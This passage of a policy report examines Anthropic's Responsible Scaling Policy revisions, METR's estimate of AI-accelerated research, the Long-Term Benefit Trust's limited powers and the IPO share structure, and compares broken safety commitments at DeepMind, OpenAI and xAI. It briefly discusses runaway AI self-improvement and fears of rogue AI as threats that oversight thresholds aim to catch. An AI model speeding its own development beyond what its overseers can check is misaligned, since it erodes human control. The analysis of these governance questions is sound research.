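Neither promise covers the most likely kind of race, in which Anthropic and its rivals are close together and one rival is careless. One promise requires Anthropic to have a clear lead, and the other requires every competitor to be safe. Both also require strong evidence, so neither applies if Anthropic cannot tell how careful a rival is. The old promise applied in all these cases. Anthropic has therefore abandoned it, although part of the obligation remains for two less likely situations.

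### Five definitions of accelerated research

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause even when the RSP did not require it. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now reaches it if it can substitute for the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

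Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still the latest version in early November. Among other changes, it narrowed access to the completely unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Fewer employees can now check whether the public version leaves out something important.

The threshold for AI research changed most often:

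| Version | What a model, or AI progress as a whole, must do |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | At the lower level, fully automate entry-level research; at the higher, dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or plausibly double the pace of progress compared with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help |
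| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), to "double the pace" of progress means to fit two years' progress into one. A company whose effective compute normally grows ninefold a year would therefore need 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily be enough, since some of their work is limited by other things, such as computing power.

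The July change matters if progress would otherwise be slowing. Suppose the pace would have fallen by half without AI, but AI keeps it steady. Under version 3.1, the threshold could be met, because AI has doubled the pace compared with what Anthropic would expect without it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it is not met, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic also tightened a second condition, which in April required only that the trend "could lead" to still greater acceleration. Since July, this has had to seem likely.

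Anthropic defends the change by pointing to the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI builds better AI. Steady progress is not evidence of such a process, so the new definition probably fits the purpose better. It is also harder to meet, and Anthropic adopted it shortly before assessing its models for a report in which the hardest question was whether they met the threshold.

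### METR's estimate

METR, the independent evaluator, had already objected to how Anthropic assessed this risk. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its findings. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how employees used its models, which METR thought had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before being able to fully automate it.

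Anthropic then gave METR much greater access. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, over 11 weeks between August and October. On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

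METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI helping with research, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain, and small differences in pace compound into large differences in progress. The last column shows what each figure would mean if progress had previously been ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example:

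| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with before | Progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks | 1.1 times | 11-fold |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times | 22-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 times | 81-fold |
| Highest result, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks | 2.9 times | 585-fold |

Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, which AI companies can train for most easily, so messier work may not be improving as quickly. Readers also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, because publishing methods for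 speeding up AI research could intensify the race, but a company would also want to hide such methods for commercial reasons.

Outsiders would have struggled to reach the same conclusion without METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. The acceleration is much clearer once internal models are included. By Mowshowitz's account, even METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 15 to 30 percent in 2026.

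### What Anthropic told the public in August

METR's findings also cast doubt on Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

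METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In Anthropic's ninefold example, a pace of 1.97 would produce about 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate, but it hid that Anthropic thought it might already have crossed the threshold.

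METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was less critical of the report's overall conclusion. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR the documents that made this criticism possible. The episode is also a good argument for outside review, because readers of the public report could not have known what it left out.

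### The threshold is met

In early November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in a technical report dated one day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the RSP lets Anthropic count acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

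Four days earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. A rough calculation suggests why Anthropic might have relied on expectations instead. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, less than the doubling that version 3.4 requires. METR's uncertainty is wide enough that Cotra could still be right.

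The rule sensibly counts expected acceleration. When AI is speeding up its own development, a company that waits for firm evidence may get it only after another generation or two of models. Anthropic acted on a forecast, as OpenAI had done in August when it restricted Astra before concluding that the model was Critical.

But meeting the threshold required Anthropic only to pursue the plans in its own column of the policy, most of which were already under way. The far stricter standard for the industry remained a recommendation. Neither promise to delay seems to have applied. Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor was close when OpenAI was rating its own latest model High in self-improvement, and showing that every competitor was safe would have been equally hard.

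The most definite new obligation is outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model. The next report is due by February 2027. Even this obligation is open to argument, because the RSP defines "highly capable" in terms of an individual model, and Anthropic has not said that any existing model qualifies. Under the 2025 version, dramatic acceleration would have required safeguards stronger than ASL-3, and Anthropic would have had to stop training and deploying the models concerned until those safeguards were in place.

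### A voluntary delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures that the RSP did not require. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company will also delay its next major model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) presented both measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, alongside principles he wants Congress or other lawmakers to adopt.

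Accounts differ on what the six-week delay covers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay in releasing the model, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause on general release. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes a delay in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. Delaying a release gives Anthropic time to improve protection against misuse, but the company could keep using the model internally, which would accelerate research. A delay in pretraining would be a short version of the pause Anthropic promised in 2023.

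The 14-day wait addresses internal use, but it is brief. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add 12 weeks in total. Anthropic could reply that it called the wait an experiment and a "first small step", and that a long wait would put it behind rivals that don't wait at all.

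Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because its benefits are great. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than the US lead over China allows. He therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations on an international slowdown. If those failed because China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

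Amodei said he could extend Anthropic's delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. The RSP does not define what would satisfy him.

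## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Amodei may decide for himself whether Anthropic's safety work is good enough by January, but he answers to a board of directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to appoint most of that board. The Trust is a small group of trustees who hold no shares in the company. Anthropic announced the Trust on September 19, 2023, the day it published its Responsible Scaling Policy.

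Stockholders normally elect and can replace the directors of a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an arrangement in which people with no financial interest in the company would eventually elect a majority of its directors.

The Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means it has no beneficiaries and serves a stated aim, in this case the same aim as Anthropic's. In an ordinary trust, beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect their duties. Under this trust agreement, Anthropic can enforce the terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but members of the public cannot. Anthropic was also never a charity, so it is not subject to the kind of state supervision that forced concessions from OpenAI.

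### How the Trust could stop something

The Trust owns a single share of Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove certain directors but gives it no claim on profits and no vote on general stockholder matters.

Accounts differ on whether the Trust can block Anthropic's decisions directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions. Descriptions of the company's documents suggest that it would have to do so through the directors it elects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, describes a right to advance notice of key board actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, says that notice is required for, for example, the transfer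 of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. The notice gives the trustees time to take the matter to their directors.

To stop the release of a dangerous model, the trustees would first have to find out about the danger, then persuade the directors they had appointed, who owe duties to the company and do not take orders from the Trust. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and recruit replacements, who might not act in time. The Trust has four of the seven seats, so it would need all four votes unless another director joined them. This process could change a company's direction over several months, but it is poorly suited to stopping a release due next week. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical. Unlike the Trust, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order a halt itself.

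### The schedule and the appointments

Anthropic gave the Trust its power in stages. According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The stages depended on both time and fundraising, but Anthropic promised that the Trust would in any event elect a majority within four years, by 2027.

Tying the schedule to fundraising was a sensible hedge against a wrong forecast. AI companies raise more when their technology improves quickly, so faster progress would tend to give the Trust its power sooner. The four-year limit also protected the Trust if fundraising went badly. But the schedule only gave the Trust the right to appoint directors, and the trustees still had to use it.

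| Director | Joined | Place in the 2023 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | First of five |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Second of five |
| Chris Liddell, former White House official and Microsoft finance chief | February 2026 | Third of five |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | None; the board has since grown to seven seats |

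Anthropic said that the Trust had appointed Narasimhan. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who chose him, but loops infers that the Trust did, because other stockholders had already filled their seats.

The Trust could have named its first director in 2023 but did not do so until May 2024. The delays for the second and third seats are harder to measure because Anthropic's announcement gave no dates for those stages. A lack of funding is unlikely to have caused these delays. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so it had probably passed any funding milestone set in 2023 long before then.

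The fourth appointment gave the Trust's choices a majority of the sitting directors more than a year before the deadline. They lost it about a month later when Kreps resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty on October 7, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by other stockholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so the vacancy gave the deciding vote to Amodei, whom the Trust is supposed to oversee.

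Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the disclosure that US companies must file before selling shares to the public, states that the Trust's directors will be a majority of the board's "authorized members", a phrase that counts empty seats. The Trust has the right to elect a majority, but for at least five months of 2026 its directors were not a majority of those sitting on the board. The trustees chose to leave it that way and could have changed it by naming another director.

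### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which at least formally keeps management from picking its overseers. loops notes that the unpublished trust agreement could contain further rules on who may serve.

Two of the Trust's five original trustees left within eight months. Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid a possible conflict of interest. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, and is now on the board of OpenAI's foundation. DeepMind's safety board had a similar problem with Elon Musk.

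The later recruits mostly made their names in other fields. In June 2025, Anthropic announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. It added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, followed in July, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October (Kahn, 2026).

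Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of these four made a career in AI safety research, as Christiano had. This matters more if the hard part of the job is noticing that a technical report understates a risk than if it is resisting pressure, as Bernanke had to in 2008. METR's experts needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast its research was accelerating, and trustees with other jobs would need their own technical staff to do the same.

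### What the Trust is known to have done

Besides electing directors, the Trust advises on changes to the safety policy. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2023 summary, any change needs the board's approval, and the board must consult the Trust first. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and if it followed this rule, it heard the trustees' views beforehand.

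Being consulted did not give the trustees a veto, and their response is not public. They may have objected and been overruled, suggested improvements that Anthropic adopted, or agreed that the promise had become unworkable. Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so the Trust had appointed at most three of the six directors. Its appointees could have tied a vote against the new policy but not won one.

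The Trust gained some influence over outside reviews of Risk Reports later that spring. It also contributes a closing commentary to Anthropic's annual report on its public benefit. Daniela Amodei writes in the report's foreword that the company has made significant progress, but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith."

There is no public record of the Trust removing a director, stopping or delaying a model, or using its directors to overrule Amodei. There is also no record of stockholders overruling the Trust. The Trust may have influenced decisions privately, which would not appear in the public record. OpenAI's committee also had no public record of intervening until its chair testified under oath in a lawsuit to two delays. No trustee is known to have testified about Anthropic.

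### The case that the Trust is weak

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the watchdog blog AI Lab Watch, argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic has not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders dislike. By Anthropic's own description, which the post starts from, the company expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but included what it called failsafe provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

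Anthropic justifies the supermajority override by describing the Trust as an experiment. A badly designed body with permanent control of an important company could do real damage, and without a failsafe nobody could correct it. Anthropic also made the required supermajorities rise as the Trust gained power, so that changes would get harder as the stakes grew. This is a good argument for having an override, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic announced the override without the percentages. At 67 percent, a few large investors and the founders might together be able to remove the Trust, while a 95 percent threshold would make it nearly impossible to change.

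The certificate of incorporation offers the Trust some protection. According to loops, it gives stockholders no way to override the Trust, and turning the Class T share into an ordinary one requires the Trust's consent. Any way to dismantle the Trust must therefore be in the trust agreement. The certificate also implies that the Trust has signed a separate voting agreement, which might restrict whom it can appoint. Neither agreement was public in early October, and on October 22 Bilanz still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

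One rule that did become public, in earlier versions of the certificate, required special approval for certain matters listed in a confidential agreement. Either 61 percent of the directors or the director elected by preferred stockholders, who are mostly outside investors, had to agree. The Trust's majority would have fallen just short on a board of five (three directors, or 60 percent) or seven (four directors, or 57 percent), so its directors could not have acted alone on those matters if the investors' director objected. The certificate no longer contains the rule, though loops suspects that a private agreement preserves some of that director's powers.

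### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), which comes to $79 billion before fees. Ahead of the sale it reorganized its voting rights. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, of which the public can buy one:

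| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
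| T | The Trust | Electing and removing its own directors | No |

The founders' 50.1 percent also applies to electing every director the Trust does not choose. Assuming a simple majority decides, the founders can fill three seats and the Trust four. Outside investors, who previously had a director of their own, can no longer be sure of electing anyone. Someone who bought a tenth of the Class A shares would have less than 5 percent of the general vote. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compares the plan to the one at Palantir, a data company whose founders also hold a special class of shares.

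This protects the Trust from investors, the group critics originally worried about. Investors cannot outvote the founders, so they presumably cannot abolish the Trust without the founders' support. But the power investors lost has gone to the founders. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Such a vote is presumably one of the "limited matters" for which Anthropic created the employees' shares.

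In 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors reversed the board's decision to dismiss Altman by threatening to dismantle the company. Anthropic's founders and staff could use a vote instead. A vote is more orderly and might prevent a reckless board from wrecking the company, but it also means that the Trust can win a serious dispute with management only if management fails to win over the employees, who often have their savings in the company's stock.

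Public investors have few votes, but commercial pressure can still reach Anthropic through its employees' savings. A long delay to a model would lower the share price, which employees can now check daily. Contracts add to the pressure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it had before the sale.

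Listing the company brings some benefits for oversight. Anthropic can now face penalties if it misleads investors, and in November it disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. However, it counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the usual requirements for independent directors.

The Trust should gain power if the founders leave. In Mowshowitz's reading, it will run Anthropic once enough of them have gone, and the headline of KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes a plan "for long after its leaders depart". Such a plan suits a company that expects to face its hardest decisions decades from now, under new executives, but Anthropic's leaders expect to face them within a few years. If they are right, the founders will probably still be there, able to overrule the Trust if the employees back them.

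## Whether speed caused the changes

Slow appointments and the founders' votes have weakened Anthropic's Trust, and neither has much to do with how fast AI is improving. The table compares the Trust with the other six arrangements.

| Arrangement | Original promise | First serious test | Outcome | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety board (2014) | A board would oversee the ethics and safety of DeepMind's technology | Whether Google would convene it again after August 2015 | Left unused, then abandoned | None published; Google's AI Principles took its place |
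| Merge-and-assist clause (2018) | OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI, and assist it | 2019, when Microsoft gained a veto over OpenAI's mergers | Left unused | None; the clause stayed on OpenAI's website |
| Profit cap and nonprofit control (2019) | Investors' returns would stop at a limit, and the mission would come first | November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman | Control applied, later revised; cap abandoned | Caps did not suit a field with many strong AGI companies |
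| AGI clause (2019) | Microsoft's license would end at AGI | 2023, when Microsoft's investment reached $13 billion | Revised twice, then abandoned | The "rapid pace of innovation" and a need for predictability |
| Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind | May 2025, when it first activated ASL-3 | Applied in 2025; promise to pause abandoned in 2026 | Ambiguous thresholds, slow governments and competition |
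| Long-Term Benefit Trust (2023) | People with no financial stake would elect most directors | The first board seat, available from 2023 | Applied, but late and with gaps | None for the delays |
| Preparedness Framework (2023) | Dangerous models would need stronger safeguards | August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Revised in 2025, applied in 2026 | Astra's possible cyber capability |

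Faster progress is one possible cause of these outcomes, along with the need for capital, competition, and the concentration of power in a few executives or a parent company. These causes are hard to separate because a technology that improves quickly also attracts money and rivals. It helps to look at when each change came, what the company said about it, and whether other companies facing the same pace did the same.

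### Before and after the acceleration

Progress sped up at least twice. The first time was after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and within a year surveyed researchers had moved their even-chance date more than a decade earlier. The second was the doubling that METR measured at Anthropic, compared with a baseline that ended in October 2025.

Speed cannot be the sole cause of the changes at AI companies, because one of the clearest failures, DeepMind's loss of its ethics board and its bid for independence, happened without it. The wording of the original promise does not seem to have been the problem, since it did not depend on a forecast of when AGI would arrive. 9to5Google, citing The Economist's magazine 1843, described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which an ethics board would control any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". Google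 objected to more independence on financial grounds, telling DeepMind that a nonprofit-style structure made no sense given how much money it had put into the company, according to The Verge's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Google also turned down the founders' suggestion of a partial spinout, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021).

OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft is a second early case. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money, so it gave Microsoft a veto over mergers little more than a year after promising to help a rival.

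Timing is much less informative about the later changes. They all came after ChatGPT, but so did most of the investment and most of the serious competition, so the dates fit three of the four explanations equally well. The second acceleration narrows the possibilities slightly. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and OpenAI removed its profit caps that October. Both changes came before the doubling that METR measured, so it cannot have caused them, although executives may have anticipated it.

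The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions. The first four changes took 29 months, and the next four took 19 weeks. This is only weak evidence that faster AI progress caused the changes, because version 3.0 was a new design that would have needed corrections at any pace. Anthropic also went about four months without another revision after those changes, during the period when METR found its research moving fastest.

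### How much of the AGI clause's end was speed

The AGI clause is the strongest evidence that speed caused the changes, because what Microsoft stood to lose from it depended directly on when AGI arrived. Microsoft accepted the clause when AGI seemed distant. When Microsoft and OpenAI dropped it, they cited the pace of innovation.

A rough calculation suggests that money raised Microsoft's expected loss from the clause more than speed did. That loss was roughly the chance of AGI before the license ran out, multiplied by what Microsoft had at stake. In 2019 the field's survey implied about a 12 percent chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2025, when the companies agreed that Microsoft would keep its rights to models even after AGI, Shane Legg's forecast implied about 68 percent. An executive who moved from the survey's estimate to Legg's would have put the risk five to six times higher. Over the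 same period Microsoft's investment grew 13-fold, from $1 billion to $13 billion.

So even on a fast forecast, the growth in the stake contributed more than the growth in the odds. On a slow forecast, the odds did not rise above the 2019 figure. The expert panel surveyed in spring 2026 used a more demanding definition of AGI, and its answers imply a lower chance than in 2019, about 8 percent between October 2025 and the end of 2030.

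The calculation probably understates the role of speed, since Microsoft would hardly have invested another $12 billion in a technology that wasn't improving. It also leaves out the dispute over OpenAI's deal with Amazon, which was the immediate cause of the final change. Faster progress made the clause dangerous to Microsoft, but the dispute determined when the companies removed it.

### What the companies said

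OpenAI blamed its turn to investors on a wrong forecast about cost, not speed. *Not for Private Gain* quotes Altman saying in 2022 that the company had not foreseen how much massive scale would matter. He said that by 2019 it had realized it needed more money than a nonprofit could raise. Its donors had given $130.5 million, about an eighth of the $1 billion announced in 2015. When OpenAI created the capped-profit company in 2019, it wrote that it was committed to its mission "regardless of how the world evolves".

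Funding was again an issue when OpenAI removed the caps. *Not for Private Gain* cites reports that investors had made their latest funding conditional on their removal. Altman explained the change by saying there were now many strong AGI companies, though he also said it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) called the completed restructuring a key step toward securing billions more. Nobody involved seems to have said that the caps had to be removed because AGI was near, and an early AGI would have been the public's best reason to want them kept.

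Anthropic explained its changes more fully than any other company. Its official announcement gave the reasons in the table. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to commit unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, put design flaws first among the reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led Anthropic's work on version 3.0. He wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and had known for some time that the prospects for regulation were poor.

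Speed plays a larger part in his detailed account than in his summary. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would cross the next major thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required protection in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. By his account, he already doubted in 2023 that a company could secure its models against leading states if AI advanced very quickly, but he thought it was still worth agreeing on the goal and starting work. If timelines turned out short and no regulation came, he thought the companies would eventually "figure something out". The drafters had therefore considered fast progress but put off deciding how to handle it.

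Competition alone does not explain the timing of Anthropic's decision, because the company already had strong rivals when it made the promise in 2023. Those rivals determined how much a pause would hurt the company, but this mattered little until a pause became likely. In February 2026 Karnofsky thought the "last possible moment" for changing the policy could come relatively soon.

He also described how an approaching threshold affects the people judging whether a model has crossed it. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. This account is more credible than most of what companies say about their own rules because it does not flatter Anthropic, though it also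 supports the change he wanted.

### The same pace, different decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same pace of progress and much the same competitors in 2026. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Speed by itself therefore does not make companies abandon their rules, since OpenAI added safeguards that summer when fast progress brought a model to the Critical threshold. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale at Anthropic in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3.

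OpenAI's new controls took weeks and left it free to release Astra in September, while Anthropic thought its higher levels might require a pause of years. A company will more readily keep a promise that delays it by a month than one that could make it lose its place in the industry, however fast the technology is moving. OpenAI's conduct is therefore poor evidence that it would have kept Anthropic's promise. The break-in at Hugging Face had also just given OpenAI a reason to slow down that had nothing to do with the framework.

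Some of the pressure for restraint came from the speed of progress itself. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui connects this to employees' resignations and public warnings by former researchers. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, which may have given it another reason to slow down. Siddiqui traces the shortage to demand for Astra, so it cannot explain the restrictions OpenAI imposed before releasing the model.

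Elon Musk's xAI incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form close to Anthropic's. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's effect on society every year, and required xAI to publish a report. In August 2025, CNBC reported from state records that xAI had given up this status by May 9, 2024. In May 2024, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI had not announced the change, and Fortune was still listing it as a public benefit corporation in May 2025.

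Speed is an unlikely reason for xAI to have dropped its benefit status, because a benefit corporation's duties do not grow as its models improve. The need for capital is not a much better explanation. xAI was raising money, but Anthropic raised $141 billion while keeping its benefit status, and OpenAI adopted the same status to attract investors. Competition does not set xAI apart either, because Anthropic faced equally intense competition. xAI differed mainly in that Musk controlled it and no nonprofit parent had to consent. That is the simplest explanation, but it is an inference, because xAI has not stated a reason.

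Concentrated power explains who could change a rule better than it explains why they wanted to. Google owned DeepMind, and OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite their contract without asking anyone else. Anthropic's board could amend its safety policy after consulting the Trust. OpenAI was less free to end nonprofit control, because two attorneys general could have opposed the plan, and the nonprofit kept part of its power. The Charter, including its promise to help a rival, also survived partly because of the attorneys general. But executives who could abandon a rule did not always do so. Altman had the formal authority to release Astra sooner, subject to OpenAI's boards, and OpenAI still restricted it. People without formal authority could also have power. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed a decision of the board that legally controlled the company.

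No single cause explains all seven cases. Ownership and money explain DeepMind's failures, while money and competition explain the end of the profit cap. Faster progress mattered most for the AGI clause and the promise to pause, because it brought a burdensome obligation closer. It also caused OpenAI to apply its framework.

### How far the evidence goes

These conclusions rest on four companies, and three of them share much of their history. OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The companies copied and responded to each other's rules, so the seven arrangements provide much less evidence than seven independent ones would. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with safety frameworks like Anthropic's in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Of those 11 frameworks, this report examines only OpenAI's, and the others might show a different pattern.

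Many of the documents are also secret. The public learned the wording of the 2019 AGI clause from a lawsuit, seven years after the companies signed it, and still cannot read OpenAI's caps or Google's agreement with DeepMind. A hidden term could change the explanation for any of these cases, as the $100 billion condition did for the AGI clause, which had looked like a promise about technology alone.

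Companies choose which reasons to publish. Competition and rapid innovation sound better than a wish to earn more, so their statements probably understate the role of money. These rules also attracted attention largely because something went wrong with them or someone fought over them, so the record probably makes such rules look weaker than they are. A rule that delays a product without a dispute rarely makes the news. OpenAI's safety committee had twice requested delays, for example, and the public found out only because its chair had to testify.

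### Promises that are easier to make than to keep

Some of these promises might not have been kept even with a perfect forecast of AI progress. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why a policy that is best to announce in advance may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

One of their examples is a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for dams or levees. If people believe it, they build elsewhere. But once houses are there, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People can work this out beforehand, so they build, and the government builds the levees. Patents pose a similar problem. The promise of a monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it.

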